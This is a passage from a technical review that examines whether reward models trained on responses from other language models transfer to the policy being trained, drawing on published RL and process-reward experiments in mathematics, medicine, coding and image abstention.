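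The researchers didn't calibrate a second reward on Qwen's own answers, so we don't know how much worse it is to use foreign ones. The average score can also look right when the ranking of answers is wrong. A judge could predict which questions Qwen usually gets right but fail to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and reinforcement learning depends on that distinction. The task also makes transfer easier, because every model's answers are graded against the same key. As in the earlier example with length and correctness, a reward model that has learned to recognise correctness is unlikely to fail just because the answers come from a different model.

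### Why a step's label can depend on the policy

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, and its training labels can depend on a model in a way that human preferences don't. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of step label. A correctness label records whether the step itself is right. A value label records how likely the step is to lead to the right final answer, which depends on who finishes the solution:

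$$V_\pi(s) = P\big(\text{correct final answer} \mid \pi \text{ continues from } s\big).$$

Developers often use value labels because a computer can produce them. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sample 15 solutions to each mathematics problem. A model called the completer then writes 16 continuations from every step, and the share that reach the right answer determines the step's label.

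Suppose a policy can begin a counting problem either by setting up a recurrence or by listing cases. A weak completer finishes correctly from the recurrence 2 times in 16 and from the list 8 times in 16. A stronger one succeeds 14 times from the recurrence and 10 times from the list. A process reward model that learned the weak completer's success rates perfectly would steer the stronger policy towards listing cases, even though that policy does better with the recurrence. More data from the weak completer wouldn't help, because the labels are already accurate for that completer. In the earlier argument about misspecification, the annotators' preferences were fixed and only the mix of responses changed, but here the correct label for a step also depends on which model completes it.

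How much the labels depend on the completer varies with the formula. If a share $p$ of the continuations succeed, the simplest "soft" label is $p$ itself. The entropy-regularised label is

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\big),$$

where a larger $\eta$ gives more credit for occasional success. For the recurrence, the soft labels are 0.13 from the weak completer and 0.88 from the strong one. With $\eta = 2$ they are 0.29 and 0.94, and with $\eta = 10$ they are 0.79 and 0.99. As $\eta$ grows the formula approaches a "hard" label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds. A high $\eta$ therefore makes the two completers agree more closely, but it also makes good and mediocre steps harder to tell apart. If none of the weak completer's continuations succeed, every version gives the step a zero, even if a stronger policy would usually finish it correctly.

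Correctness labels avoid this problem. For PRM800K, a public dataset built from GPT-4 solutions, humans judged whether individual steps were correct, and those judgements don't depend on which model would complete the solution. But all the steps come from GPT-4, so a reward model trained on them may have to score unfamiliar steps when it is used on another policy.

Process reward models also make mistakes that have little to do with whether their training responses came from the policy. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are labelled correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. They argue that, under the usual training loss, this imbalance makes models tend to approve plausible steps. On a benchmark of step errors, one Qwen process reward model correctly classified 95% of correct steps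 but only 31% of incorrect ones. A process reward model that does badly on a new policy's responses may therefore have done badly on the old policy's responses too.

### Process reward models on stronger policies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their process reward models work with policies other than the ones that produced the training data. They built one training set with Mistral-MetaMath-7B and another with DeepSeek-math-7B-instruct, using the same model as writer and completer each time. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer, then the accuracy after best-of-64 selection, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (primary-school level) and the harder MATH500.

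| Policy | Source of the reward model's data | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Itself | 78.1 → 89.5 | 29.4 → 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-math-7B-instruct | Itself | 82.0 → 90.0 | 42.8 → 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 88.2 → 90.7 | 51.0 → 57.0 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-math-7B-instruct | – | 66.2 → 70.4 |

All four policies improved, but the gains were smaller with foreign data. On MATH500, the matched policies gained 11.9 and 10.7 points, while the others gained 6.0 and 4.2. The policies tested with foreign data were also stronger, so they had fewer errors to fix. Comparing the share of errors removed narrows the MATH500 gap considerably but doesn't close it. Selection removed 17% and 19% of errors for the matched policies and 12% for each of the others. On GSM8K the gap in this share is larger, at 52% and 44% for the matched policies against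 21% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL.

Even that adjustment is rough, because a strong policy's remaining errors tend to be on harder problems, where it may produce no correct answer to select. Training a reward model on OpenMath2's or DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's own solutions would resolve the question, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this.

They attribute the smaller gains to the step labels. A weak completer can't reach the right answer from some good steps, so the reward model learns to score those steps low and then underrates a stronger policy that could finish from them. This is the recurrence problem again, and it probably does happen. But the results from their outcome reward model, which scores only whole solutions, are hard to reconcile with it as the main explanation. That model's labels record whether the final answer is right, so they don't depend on a completer. It was trained on the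 same Mistral data and transferred worse. On GSM8K it raised Mistral-MetaMath-7B from 78.1% to 88.1%, but with 64 samples it left DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL at 88.1%, slightly below the policy's accuracy without selection. Unfamiliar responses appear to make a reward model less accurate even when the labels mean the same thing for every policy.

The way accuracy changes with N also suggests something besides underrated steps. Agrawal and colleagues analyse best-of-N with a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each answer. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are correct, and the reward model accepts every correct answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then as N grows the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches

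$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the limit is 81% if the reward model accepts a tenth of wrong answers and 68% if it accepts a fifth. Rejecting correct answers does less harm on its own. If the reward model accepts no wrong answers, the chance of a correct selection still approaches 100%, but more slowly, because enough samples will include a correct answer that it accepts. If it also accepts some wrong answers, rejecting correct ones lowers the limit. For example, when it accepts a tenth of wrong answers, rejecting half of the correct ones lowers the limit from 81% to 68%.

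OpenMath2's accuracy hardly moved after N = 8, and with the soft-label reward model it fell from 69.3% at N = 16 to 68.3% at N = 64. If underrated steps were the only problem, more samples should have kept helping, or at least done no harm, so the reward model may also overrate some of the new policy's wrong answers. This analysis applies only loosely because real scores are graded, and the one-point drop amounts to five MATH500 problems. Zhang and colleagues also saw signs of over-optimisation with the matched DeepSeek policy, so foreign data can't be the only cause.

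Liu and colleagues compared six process reward models, using each to select or search for answers from two policies, one based on Mistral and the other on Qwen. The best reward models differed between the two policies. They also cite work on advanced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, in which selecting answers using a model's own internal signals worked better than using external process reward models, by at least 3.3%. That advantage could come from a closer match between the signals and the model's answers, but a strong reasoning model may also be a better judge than the external models available.

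### MASPRM and a change of model family

The best evidence that a process reward model can work across model families comes from *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025). The policy is a team of agents, each a copy of the same language model with its own role, such as planning, solving or checking. MASPRM scores the messages that the agents pass to each other. Yazdani and colleagues trained it on the work of Qwen2.5-1.5B agents, then used it unchanged with Llama 3.2 3B agents.

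Its value labels come from a tree search during data collection, which tried alternative messages at each point and traced the correctness of the final answers back to the messages that led to them. The scorer, built on Qwen2.5-7B, learned with the Bradley-Terry loss to prefer the more successful of two alternative messages. At test time, its scores guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores partial solutions and spends more effort on the promising ones. The baseline in the table guides the same search by policy likelihood, the probability that the agents' own model assigns to each message.

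| Test | Qwen agents: likelihood → MASPRM | Gain | Llama agents: likelihood → MASPRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 → 82.9 | 20.4 | 64.1 → 75.3 | 11.2 |
| MATH | 42.5 → 51.8 | 9.3 | 43.4 → 52.1 | 8.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.5 → 75.2 | 14.7 | 61.9 → 74.9 | 13.0 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 36.5 → 45.5 | 9.0 | 37.4 → 46.1 | 8.7 |

A scorer trained on Qwen's messages raised the Llama agents' results by 8.7 to 13.0 points, so it is far better than no trained scorer. The loss from changing model family is the difference between the two gain columns, which is under two points on three of the tests and 9.2 points on GSM8K. Both teams started from nearly the same baseline on GSM8K, so a difference in room for improvement doesn't explain the loss there. Nobody trained a scorer on the Llama agents' messages, so these differences are only estimates of the loss from foreign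 data.

The loss on GSM8K also depends on the search method. Yazdani and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each stage. With a narrow beam, the gain on GSM8K was 18.4 points for the Qwen agents and 16.2 for the Llama agents. One possible reason is that beam search uses only the order of the scores at each stage, while tree search averages scores from different parts of the tree. MASPRM's training compared only alternatives at the same point, so it did not force scores from different points onto a common scale. A new family of agents could therefore shift the scores at some points relative to others without much affecting the order at each point.

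So much of the ability may also have transferred because both messages in each training pair came from the same model, in the same role and after the same conversation. Features that all of Qwen's messages share couldn't distinguish the two, so learning them would have helped the scorer less than it would help a reward model trained on pairs that mix model families.

Changing the questions usually hurt MASPRM more than changing the agents did. With Qwen agents throughout, a scorer trained on GSM8K instead of MATH lost 3.9 points on MATH, while changing the agents reduced the gain by 0.6 points. The corresponding losses were 6.1 and 1.7 points on MMLU, 3.7 and 0.3 on LogiQA, and an almost equal 9.3 and 9.2 on GSM8K. LeVine and colleagues found that changing the responses mattered more than changing the prompts, but they translated responses into French, which is a bigger change than having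 another English-language model write them.

The scorer's size may also account for part of the transfer. With the Qwen agents, a scorer built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved GSM8K results under tree search by only 7.3 points, compared with 20.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Yazdani and colleagues tested transfer to a different model family only with the larger scorer, which is more than twice the size of the Llama agents it scored. Some of the transfer may come from the larger model's ability to solve the problems, which it had before it was trained on Qwen's messages.

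## Does training on the policy's own responses produce a better policy?

In the few experiments that have trained policies both ways, matched responses produced better policies, but by small margins: 4.4 points of win rate on medical questions, two to three points on competition mathematics and 1.2 points on primary-school mathematics. Each figure comes from comparing one trained policy with another, so chance variation between training runs could explain part of the difference.

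The medical and competition experiments both train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses and the reward model scores them. Each response then receives an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For example, four responses that score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82.

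Subtracting the mean removes anything that shifts every score in the group equally. If a reward model trained on Gemini's answers lowers the scores of all of Qwen's answers equally because of their style, GRPO is unaffected. The reward model only has to rank several answers by the same policy to the same prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation makes scores that range from 0.30 to 0.31 produce advantages as large as scores that range from 0 to 1, so the policy trains on the small differences even if they are noise.

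### Medical answers from Qwen or Gemini

The medical experiment in *Chasing the Tail*, introduced earlier, used Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro as the foreign model and GPT-4.1 as both labeller and judge. For each of 5,000 medical prompts, Zhang and colleagues collected one pair of responses from Qwen and one from Gemini. They trained reward models on the Qwen pairs, the Gemini pairs or both, then ran GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and measured win rates against Qwen3-8B on 1,000 new prompts.

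| Reward model's training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| Policy-matched (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Foreign (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

The foreign pairs still produced 73% of the matched pairs' win-rate gain and 82% of their HealthBench gain. With 1,000 test prompts, the 4.4-point difference in win rate is a little over twice its standard error, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. That standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. The HealthBench scores may also be less precise than the four decimal places reported. For a policy fine-tuned directly on Gemini's answers, the paper gives a score of 0.2999 in one table and 0.3094 in another, a discrepancy 40% as large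 as the gap between matched and foreign pairs.

That fine-tuned policy had a win rate of 25.8%. It did better on both measures than the policy trained with the Gemini-based reward model, whichever HealthBench score is right. Gemini's answers were more useful as examples for the policy to imitate than as training data for a reward model.

Gemini's answers were better but produced a worse reward model. As with MASPRM, both responses in each pair came from the same model, so a general preference for Gemini's style over Qwen's couldn't lower the loss. But two Gemini answers are usually both good. A reward model trained on them might learn to prefer the more complete of two treatment plans but get few examples of wrong diagnoses, and Qwen3-8B-Base probably makes more basic mistakes. The drop could therefore come from the gap in quality between the two models, their different styles, or both.

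### Did the mixture teach surface features?

Adding the Gemini pairs to the Qwen pairs raised the win rate by 3.9 points but barely changed the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that an AI judge rates highly rather than real medical ability.

The mixture also contained twice as much data, with 5,000 pairs from each model. GPT-4.1 both labeled the pairs and judged the win rate, so training on more of its labels should bring a policy closer to its preferences, regardless of which model wrote the responses. The extra labels are less likely to help on HealthBench, where experts wrote the criteria. Zhang and colleagues didn't train on 10,000 Qwen pairs, which would have tested this explanation.

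Training the reward model on Gemini pairs alone, instead of matched pairs, reduced the policy's win-rate gain by 27% and its HealthBench gain by 18%. This also fits poorly with their reading. If the Gemini pairs had mainly taught the reward model what GPT-4.1 favors, the switch should have hurt HealthBench more than the win rate.

Using GPT-4.1 as both labeller and judge was deliberate, since it prevents disagreements between the two from affecting the result. It doesn't obviously favour matched or foreign pairs, so the comparison between them is still fair. But a higher win rate here means only that GPT-4.1 prefers the answers, and a doctor might not. Zhang and colleagues took the result as a reason to stop training reward models on Gemini's responses and use those responses to write grading rubrics instead.

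### Competition mathematics with a weaker and a stronger foreign writer

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, deal with the quality problem by using responses from two foreign models, one weaker than the policy and one stronger. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B. The weaker model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has more parameters but is worse at these problems. The stronger model is Qwen3-8B, from the policy's own family.

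Their reward models start from Qwen3-32B and reason in text before giving a score. To build the matched training set, they sampled 16 answers per problem from the policy and used GPT-OSS-120B to label each answer correct or incorrect. Balancing the two labels left 18,774 examples. They then trained the reward model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. They trained the foreign reward models the same way from the same base model, but on answers from Llama or Qwen3-8B.

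Each reward model then supervised the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based program can't check. The reward model scored one answer at a time, without access to the correct solution. The table shows the policy's accuracy on problems from five recent mathematics contests. It also includes a Qwen3-32B that Aggarwal and colleagues prompted to grade the answers without training it for the task.

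| Source of the reward model's training answers | AIME24 | AIME25 | BRUMO25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | 45.22 | 36.20 | 49.78 | 23.30 | 21.44 | 35.20 |
| None (prompted Qwen3-32B) | 54.38 | 43.53 | 53.76 | 26.70 | 31.02 | 41.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (foreign, weaker) | 57.09 | 44.37 | 48.96 | 26.87 | 28.12 | 41.08 |
| Qwen3-8B (foreign, stronger) | 54.99 | 45.82 | 50.00 | 23.55 | 27.71 | 40.41 |
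| Qwen3-1.7B (policy-matched) | 57.91 | 44.17 | 54.16 | 33.30 | 27.50 | 43.41 |

Both foreign reward models raised the policy's average by more than five points, but the same Qwen3-32B raised it slightly more when prompted without any training. Compared with using the prompted model, training the reward model on Llama's answers lowered the policy's final average by 0.8 points and training it on Qwen3-8B's lowered it by 1.5, while training it on the policy's own answers raised it by 1.5. Aggarwal and colleagues write that the foreign reward models' training did not carry over to the policy, which is true only in comparison with the prompted model.

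Responses from both foreign models produced worse results than the policy's own, although one model was weaker than the policy and the other stronger. The gap therefore can't be due only to the foreign model being too strong, which was a possible explanation in the medical experiment. Qwen3-8B is in the same family as the policy, but its responses produced slightly worse results than Llama's.

The size of the advantage is much less certain, partly because each contest has only about 30 problems. The matched and Llama-trained reward models have the same average on AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25, so the whole difference between them comes from the other two contests. Those two contests also account for 93% of the matched model's lead over the reward model trained on Qwen3-8B's answers.

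The HMMT24 scores also look inconsistent. Aggarwal and colleagues say every score averages 16 attempts per problem, but the matched score of 33.30, the prompted model's 26.70 and the starting policy's 23.30 are what 10, 8 and 7 correct answers out of 30 would give, rounded to one decimal place. Several other HMMT24 scores fit this pattern, though the two foreign ones don't. The most likely explanation is that some entries come from a single attempt. If so, the matched reward model's lead on HMMT24 is two problems over the prompted model and three over the starting policy, with one attempt per problem.

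Without HMMT24, the averages are 45.9 for the matched reward model, 45.7 for the prompted model and 44.6 for each of the foreign ones. The penalty for foreign answers shrinks to 1.3 points, and the matched model leads the prompted one, which wasn't trained as a reward model, by only 0.2. Other results in the paper favour matched training more. On separate physics problems, the policy's accuracy was 18.75% with the matched reward model and 16.48% with the prompted one, but Aggarwal and colleagues didn't report physics results for the foreign reward models.

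### Why all three reward models did well in validation

All three reward models improved on their own validation data, which came from the same model as their training data. Validation therefore measured $A_{\mu \to \mu}$, the accuracy on the training writer's answers, though for single answers instead of pairs. Supervising the policy depends on $A_{\mu \to \pi}$, the accuracy on the policy's answers, which is the same only when the policy wrote the training answers. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report this accuracy for the foreign reward models. They suggest that these models failed to generalise, but don't test how.

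Training can raise a reward model's validation accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the policy's answers. Suppose that 60% of Llama's wrong answers contain an obvious arithmetic slip, compared with 20% of the policy's wrong answers, and that no correct answers contain one. A reward model that accepts every answer without a slip will be right on 80% of a balanced set of Llama's answers but only 60% of a balanced set of the policy's. If the untrained model was 70% accurate on both sets, training raised its validation accuracy by 10 points and lowered its accuracy on the policy's answers by 10 points.

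Validation accuracy can also improve without helping GRPO. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and the validation set contains equal numbers of each. A reward model that accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one will be 80% accurate. But it gives the same score to all the policy's answers to a given problem, so no answer has an advantage and the policy learns nothing. A matched reward model can have this problem too, which may partly explain why matched training raised Qwen3-32B's validation accuracy by 10 points but the policy's average by only 1.5.

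Validation scores aren't comparable between reward models trained on different models' responses. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Llama's answers were the easiest to judge, followed by Qwen3-1.7B's and then Qwen3-8B's. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest validation score would therefore tend to choose the one trained on the weakest model's responses.

When training stops can also affect these comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy supervised by a trained reasoning reward model peaked at an Elo score of 803, based on the gold model's judgements. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy supervised by the untrained version. Aggarwal and colleagues give only one final score for each policy, so their results don't show whether the foreign reward models limited how good the policy could become or only made it decline sooner.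 In both their experiment and the medical one, the matched responses came from the starting policy. Unlike Anthropic in 2022, neither team collected new responses as the policy changed.

### Matched responses are not enough

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a small reward model from Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy, to judge that model's own answers. The reward model's accuracy hardly improved, and the policy did worse with it as grader than with Qwen3-1.7B without this training. The policy averaged 37.79 instead of 38.84 on the contests, and its accuracy on the physics problems was 15.11% instead of 17.84%.

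They conclude that the reward model has to be considerably more capable than the policy. Prompting Qwen3-32B instead of Qwen3-1.7B to grade the answers raised the contest average by 3.0 points, about as much as the largest gap between matched and foreign answers. But a larger grader doesn't always give a better result. When GPT-OSS-120B, which had supplied the training labels, scored the policy's answers itself, the average was 41.29, lower than with the matched Qwen3-32B reward model.

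### A teacher's answers or the student's

*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources in distillation, where a large "teacher" model, here Llama3-70B, helps to train a small "student", here Llama3-1B. After fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and before any reinforcement learning, the student solved 61.41% of GSM8K. The team labelled answers by whether they matched the one the teacher gave most often, so they needed no answer key.

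Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained only on the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K to 62.85%. With a reward model that the paper describes as trained on the student's own answers, accuracy reached 64.06%. The difference is 16 of the 1,319 test problems.

The paper attributes the gap to distribution shift, but the two reward models differed in more than the source of their answers. The second was part of the team's full method, so it also trained on the teacher's correct answers. Its loss had extra terms that ranked the student's correct answers above the student's wrong ones, and the teacher's correct answers above the student's. The teacher-only reward model was trained only to classify answers as correct or incorrect. The teacher also solves 93% of GSM8K, so its answers contain relatively few mistakes to learn from.

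Two other features of the design probably narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers had already made the two models' writing more alike. The training procedure also capped the reward at zero whenever the student's answer disagreed with the teacher's usual one, which corrected many of the reward model's mistakes regardless of its training data.

The team also varied the proportions of teacher and student answers in the reward model's training data, but this had little effect on how well the model distinguished good answers from bad ones. If distribution shift caused the gap, it may matter only when the training data has almost no student answers or none at all.

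### Choosing among a coding agent's attempts

Experiments with coding agents test the reward model by using it to select from several attempts at the same task. The policy's parameters stay fixed, so these experiments avoid drift and much of the run-to-run variation of reinforcement learning.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-32B as the agent and a reward model to choose the best of its eight attempts. The agent resolved the most tasks, 27%, when the reward model was trained on a mixture of the agent's own attempts and attempts by Claude and GPT models. Training on the agent's attempts alone brought a moderate improvement. With training on the Claude and GPT attempts alone, the share of tasks resolved levelled off at around 22%.

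The amount of data may explain some of this. The researchers had 875 successful attempts by the agent and 443 by the foreign models, and they added an equal number of failures to each group. Unless they made the sets the same size for this comparison, the mixture was about three times as large as the foreign set and 1.5 times as large as the agent's.

The later *SWE-RM* (2025) compared reward models trained on the agent's own attempts, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and on a mixture. The agent was a Qwen3-Coder model. Training on its own attempts sometimes made the reward model better at choosing a solution, notably for the Max version of the agent. But the researchers preferred the mixture because it gave the best overall balance between choosing solutions, separating successes from failures, and producing well-calibrated confidence. In both coding experiments, the agent's own attempts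 were valuable, but the training set could include other models' attempts too.

### HumblePRM and the missing matched condition

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) shows that a reward model can improve a policy from another family without training on that policy's responses. The policies answer questions about images, and the goal is to make them decline when an image is too ambiguous to support a safe answer. For example, an unlabelled pile of capsules might be vitamins or illegal drugs.

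Reddy and colleagues trained two reward models, both starting from Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on 3,000 examples in which a model describes an image, judges whether the evidence is sufficient and then responds. Small GPT, Gemini and Claude models wrote these examples, some with deliberate mistakes in the description or the judgement. One reward model, HumblePRM, learned from a label on every step, and the other learned only from a label on the final response. Reddy and colleagues used both to train Qwen 3.5 2B and then Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from a different family.

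| Policy | Reward model | Clear images | Ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 47.42% | 48.66% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Outcome labels | 54.67% | 48.34% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Step labels (HumblePRM) | 54.08% | 61.55% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.08% | 58.97% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Outcome labels | 62.58% | 55.42% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Step labels (HumblePRM) | 63.17% | 63.59% |

On ambiguous images, the score is the share of responses in which the policy declines because of the ambiguity, as judged by GPT-5.4. HumblePRM raised Gemma's score by 4.6 points, while the outcome reward model lowered it by 3.6. Both reward models trained on the same examples, so the source of the responses can't explain why only one helped. Step labels beat outcome labels by 8.2 points on the Gemma policy and 13.2 points on the Qwen policy.

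GPT, Gemini and Claude wrote the reward models' training examples, so the responses were foreign to both the Qwen and Gemma policies. The reward models were based on Qwen, so they shared a lineage with the Qwen policy but not with Gemma. The effect of lineage is also unclear, because Gemma is a larger model and started with a score more than 10 points higher. We don't know how much foreign responses hurt performance without another reward model trained on Gemma's own descriptions and judgements.

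Reddy and colleagues also fine-tuned each policy on 1,000 of the reward model's training examples before reinforcement learning, so that it would produce the right steps. This probably brought the policy's responses closer to those the reward model had seen, which would make transfer easier. Some of the 4.6-point gain may also come from this fine-tuning rather than from HumblePRM, since the "None" rows show the policies before any fine-tuning.

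The outcome reward model's apparent harm to Gemma is even less certain. The 3.6-point drop is about one and a half times its standard error, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different seeds. GPT-5.4 also graded responses to ambiguous images under another rubric, which separated abstaining from helping. Under that rubric, Gemma's abstention rate rose from 12.1% to 28.5% with the outcome reward model and to 38.8% with HumblePRM. HumblePRM did better than the outcome reward model under both rubrics, but the outcome reward model appeared to harm Gemma under the first and help it under the second.

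## When do responses from other models help?

The strongest reason to use foreign responses is that a weak policy may not generate the examples most useful for training its reward model. Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards whatever scores highest, so the reward model eventually has to distinguish very good answers from slightly better ones, and a weak policy rarely generates either. Zhang and colleagues make this argument and support it with a theorem in the same paper as their medical experiment, which favoured matched responses.

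### Why mistakes about the best responses cost most

A response's true reward is defined here as the fraction of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, so a reward of 0.9 means it is better than 90% of them. The true rewards of the starting policy's responses are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward model's score depends only on the true reward, through a function $f$, and that the scores are spread evenly too. Under these assumptions, the reward model can put responses in the wrong order but can't bunch their scores together.

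By the solution given earlier, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective weights each response by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score. Its average true reward is

$$\int_0^1 f^{-1}(s)\; \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}\; ds.$$

Here $f^{-1}(s)$ is the true reward of the responses that score $s$. The fraction is how many times as often the trained policy writes those responses as the starting policy does. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 10 for the highest score, 0.07 for a score of 0.5 and less than 0.001 for the lowest. About 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top-scoring tenth. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats regardless of how the reward model ranks the responses, about the same as for best-of-9 sampling.

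The table evaluates the formula at $\beta = 0.1$ for reward models with different mistakes. The starting policy's average is 0.5.

| Reward model's ordering | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.900 |
| Reversed within the worst half | 0.898 |
| Reversed within the best half | 0.595 |
| Reversed within the best tenth | 0.890 |
| Reversed within the other nine-tenths | 0.642 |
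| Best and worst tenths exchanged | 0.331 |

Reversing the ranking of the best half of responses does about 150 times as much harm as reversing that of the worst half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough to guide reinforcement learning.

How far this holds depends on how hard the developer optimises, because accuracy among the very best responses matters most once the policy has moved a long way. At $\beta = 0.1$, reversing the order of the best tenth loses only 0.01, because those responses are almost equally good, while reversing the order of the other nine-tenths loses 0.26. At $\beta = 0.02$, where the KL divergence is 2.9 nats, the losses are 0.061 and 0.006 respectively.

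In the last row of the table, exchanging the best and worst tenths leaves the policy worse than it was before training. A reward model has to recognise the policy's bad responses to avoid such mistakes, so training it only on excellent responses is risky. The policy's own samples are the obvious source of bad responses. The theorem therefore supports adding excellent responses more strongly than it supports replacing the policy's own.

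The theorem also doesn't cover the main risk of foreign data, which is that the reward model learns to favour a particular model's phrasing, such as Gemini's. It assumes the score depends only on the true reward, so two equally good answers always get the same score, whatever their style.

### Turning strong responses into rubrics

Matched data contains few excellent responses. If a developer samples 5,000 pairs from the policy, only about 50 will contain two responses from the policy's best tenth, and probably none will contain two from its best hundredth. The developer can buy as many strong medical answers as it wants from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reward model trained on 5,000 pairs of them produced a worse policy than the one trained on matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have trained successful reward models on foreign responses, using up to 20 million samples. Specialised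 fields such as medicine rarely have that much data.

Their solution is to use the foreign responses to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to one prompt. The procedure is:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3.
2. Stronger models answer the prompt. The most varied version uses 16 responses per prompt from a pool of models that includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.
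3. The current rubric scores these responses, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two. It looks for differences in quality that the rubric misses and revises the criteria to capture them.
4. Step 3 repeats with the revised rubric, so each round concentrates on the responses that now score highest.

No reward model trains on the responses. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1-mini checks each of the policy's answers against the finished rubric, and the reward is

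$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i V_i(x, y)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and pain at the inner corner of the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. Only one called for an urgent scan to confirm it. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for the scan, along with other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. This kind of criterion applies to any model's answer, whereas a reward model trained on the same pair might have learned to prefer the better answer's layout.

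The table shows the health results for Qwen3-8B-Base, with the same judge and benchmark as in the earlier experiment.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| None (initial rubric) | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.2912 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
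| Four pairs from the varied pool | 34.4% | 0.3513 |

Refining the initial rubric on strong, varied responses raised its win rate by 12.7 points and its HealthBench score by 0.05. Win rates rose by 12.4 points on finance prompts and 8.4 points on a set of general prompts. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and declined, while those trained with the refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

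The final policy also did better on both measures than the policy trained with the matched reward model, which had a win rate of 26.8%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the response source, because the methods differ in many other ways. The rubric method uses GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as graders, while the matched reward model started from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even the initial rubric, which used no responses, nearly equalled the matched reward model on HealthBench.

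Comparisons within the table are more informative. The number, quality and variety of the pairs all seem to matter, and one pair from the weaker Gemini model brought almost no improvement. But Zhang and colleagues didn't refine a rubric on Qwen3-8B-Base's own responses, so we can't tell whether the policy's best answers, picked from a large sample, would have worked as well.

They also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. Ties counted as errors, so agreement could fall below 50%. On pairs from Qwen3-8B, which stood in for high-reward responses, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubric to 47.9% with the one from the varied pool. On pairs written by the starting policy, it rose from 66.2% to 69.8%, so foreign responses also improved the grading of ordinary matched ones. Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone gave slightly higher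 agreement on the high-reward pairs, at 49.2%, but a weaker policy. The difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that accuracy on high-reward responses determines how good the policy is.

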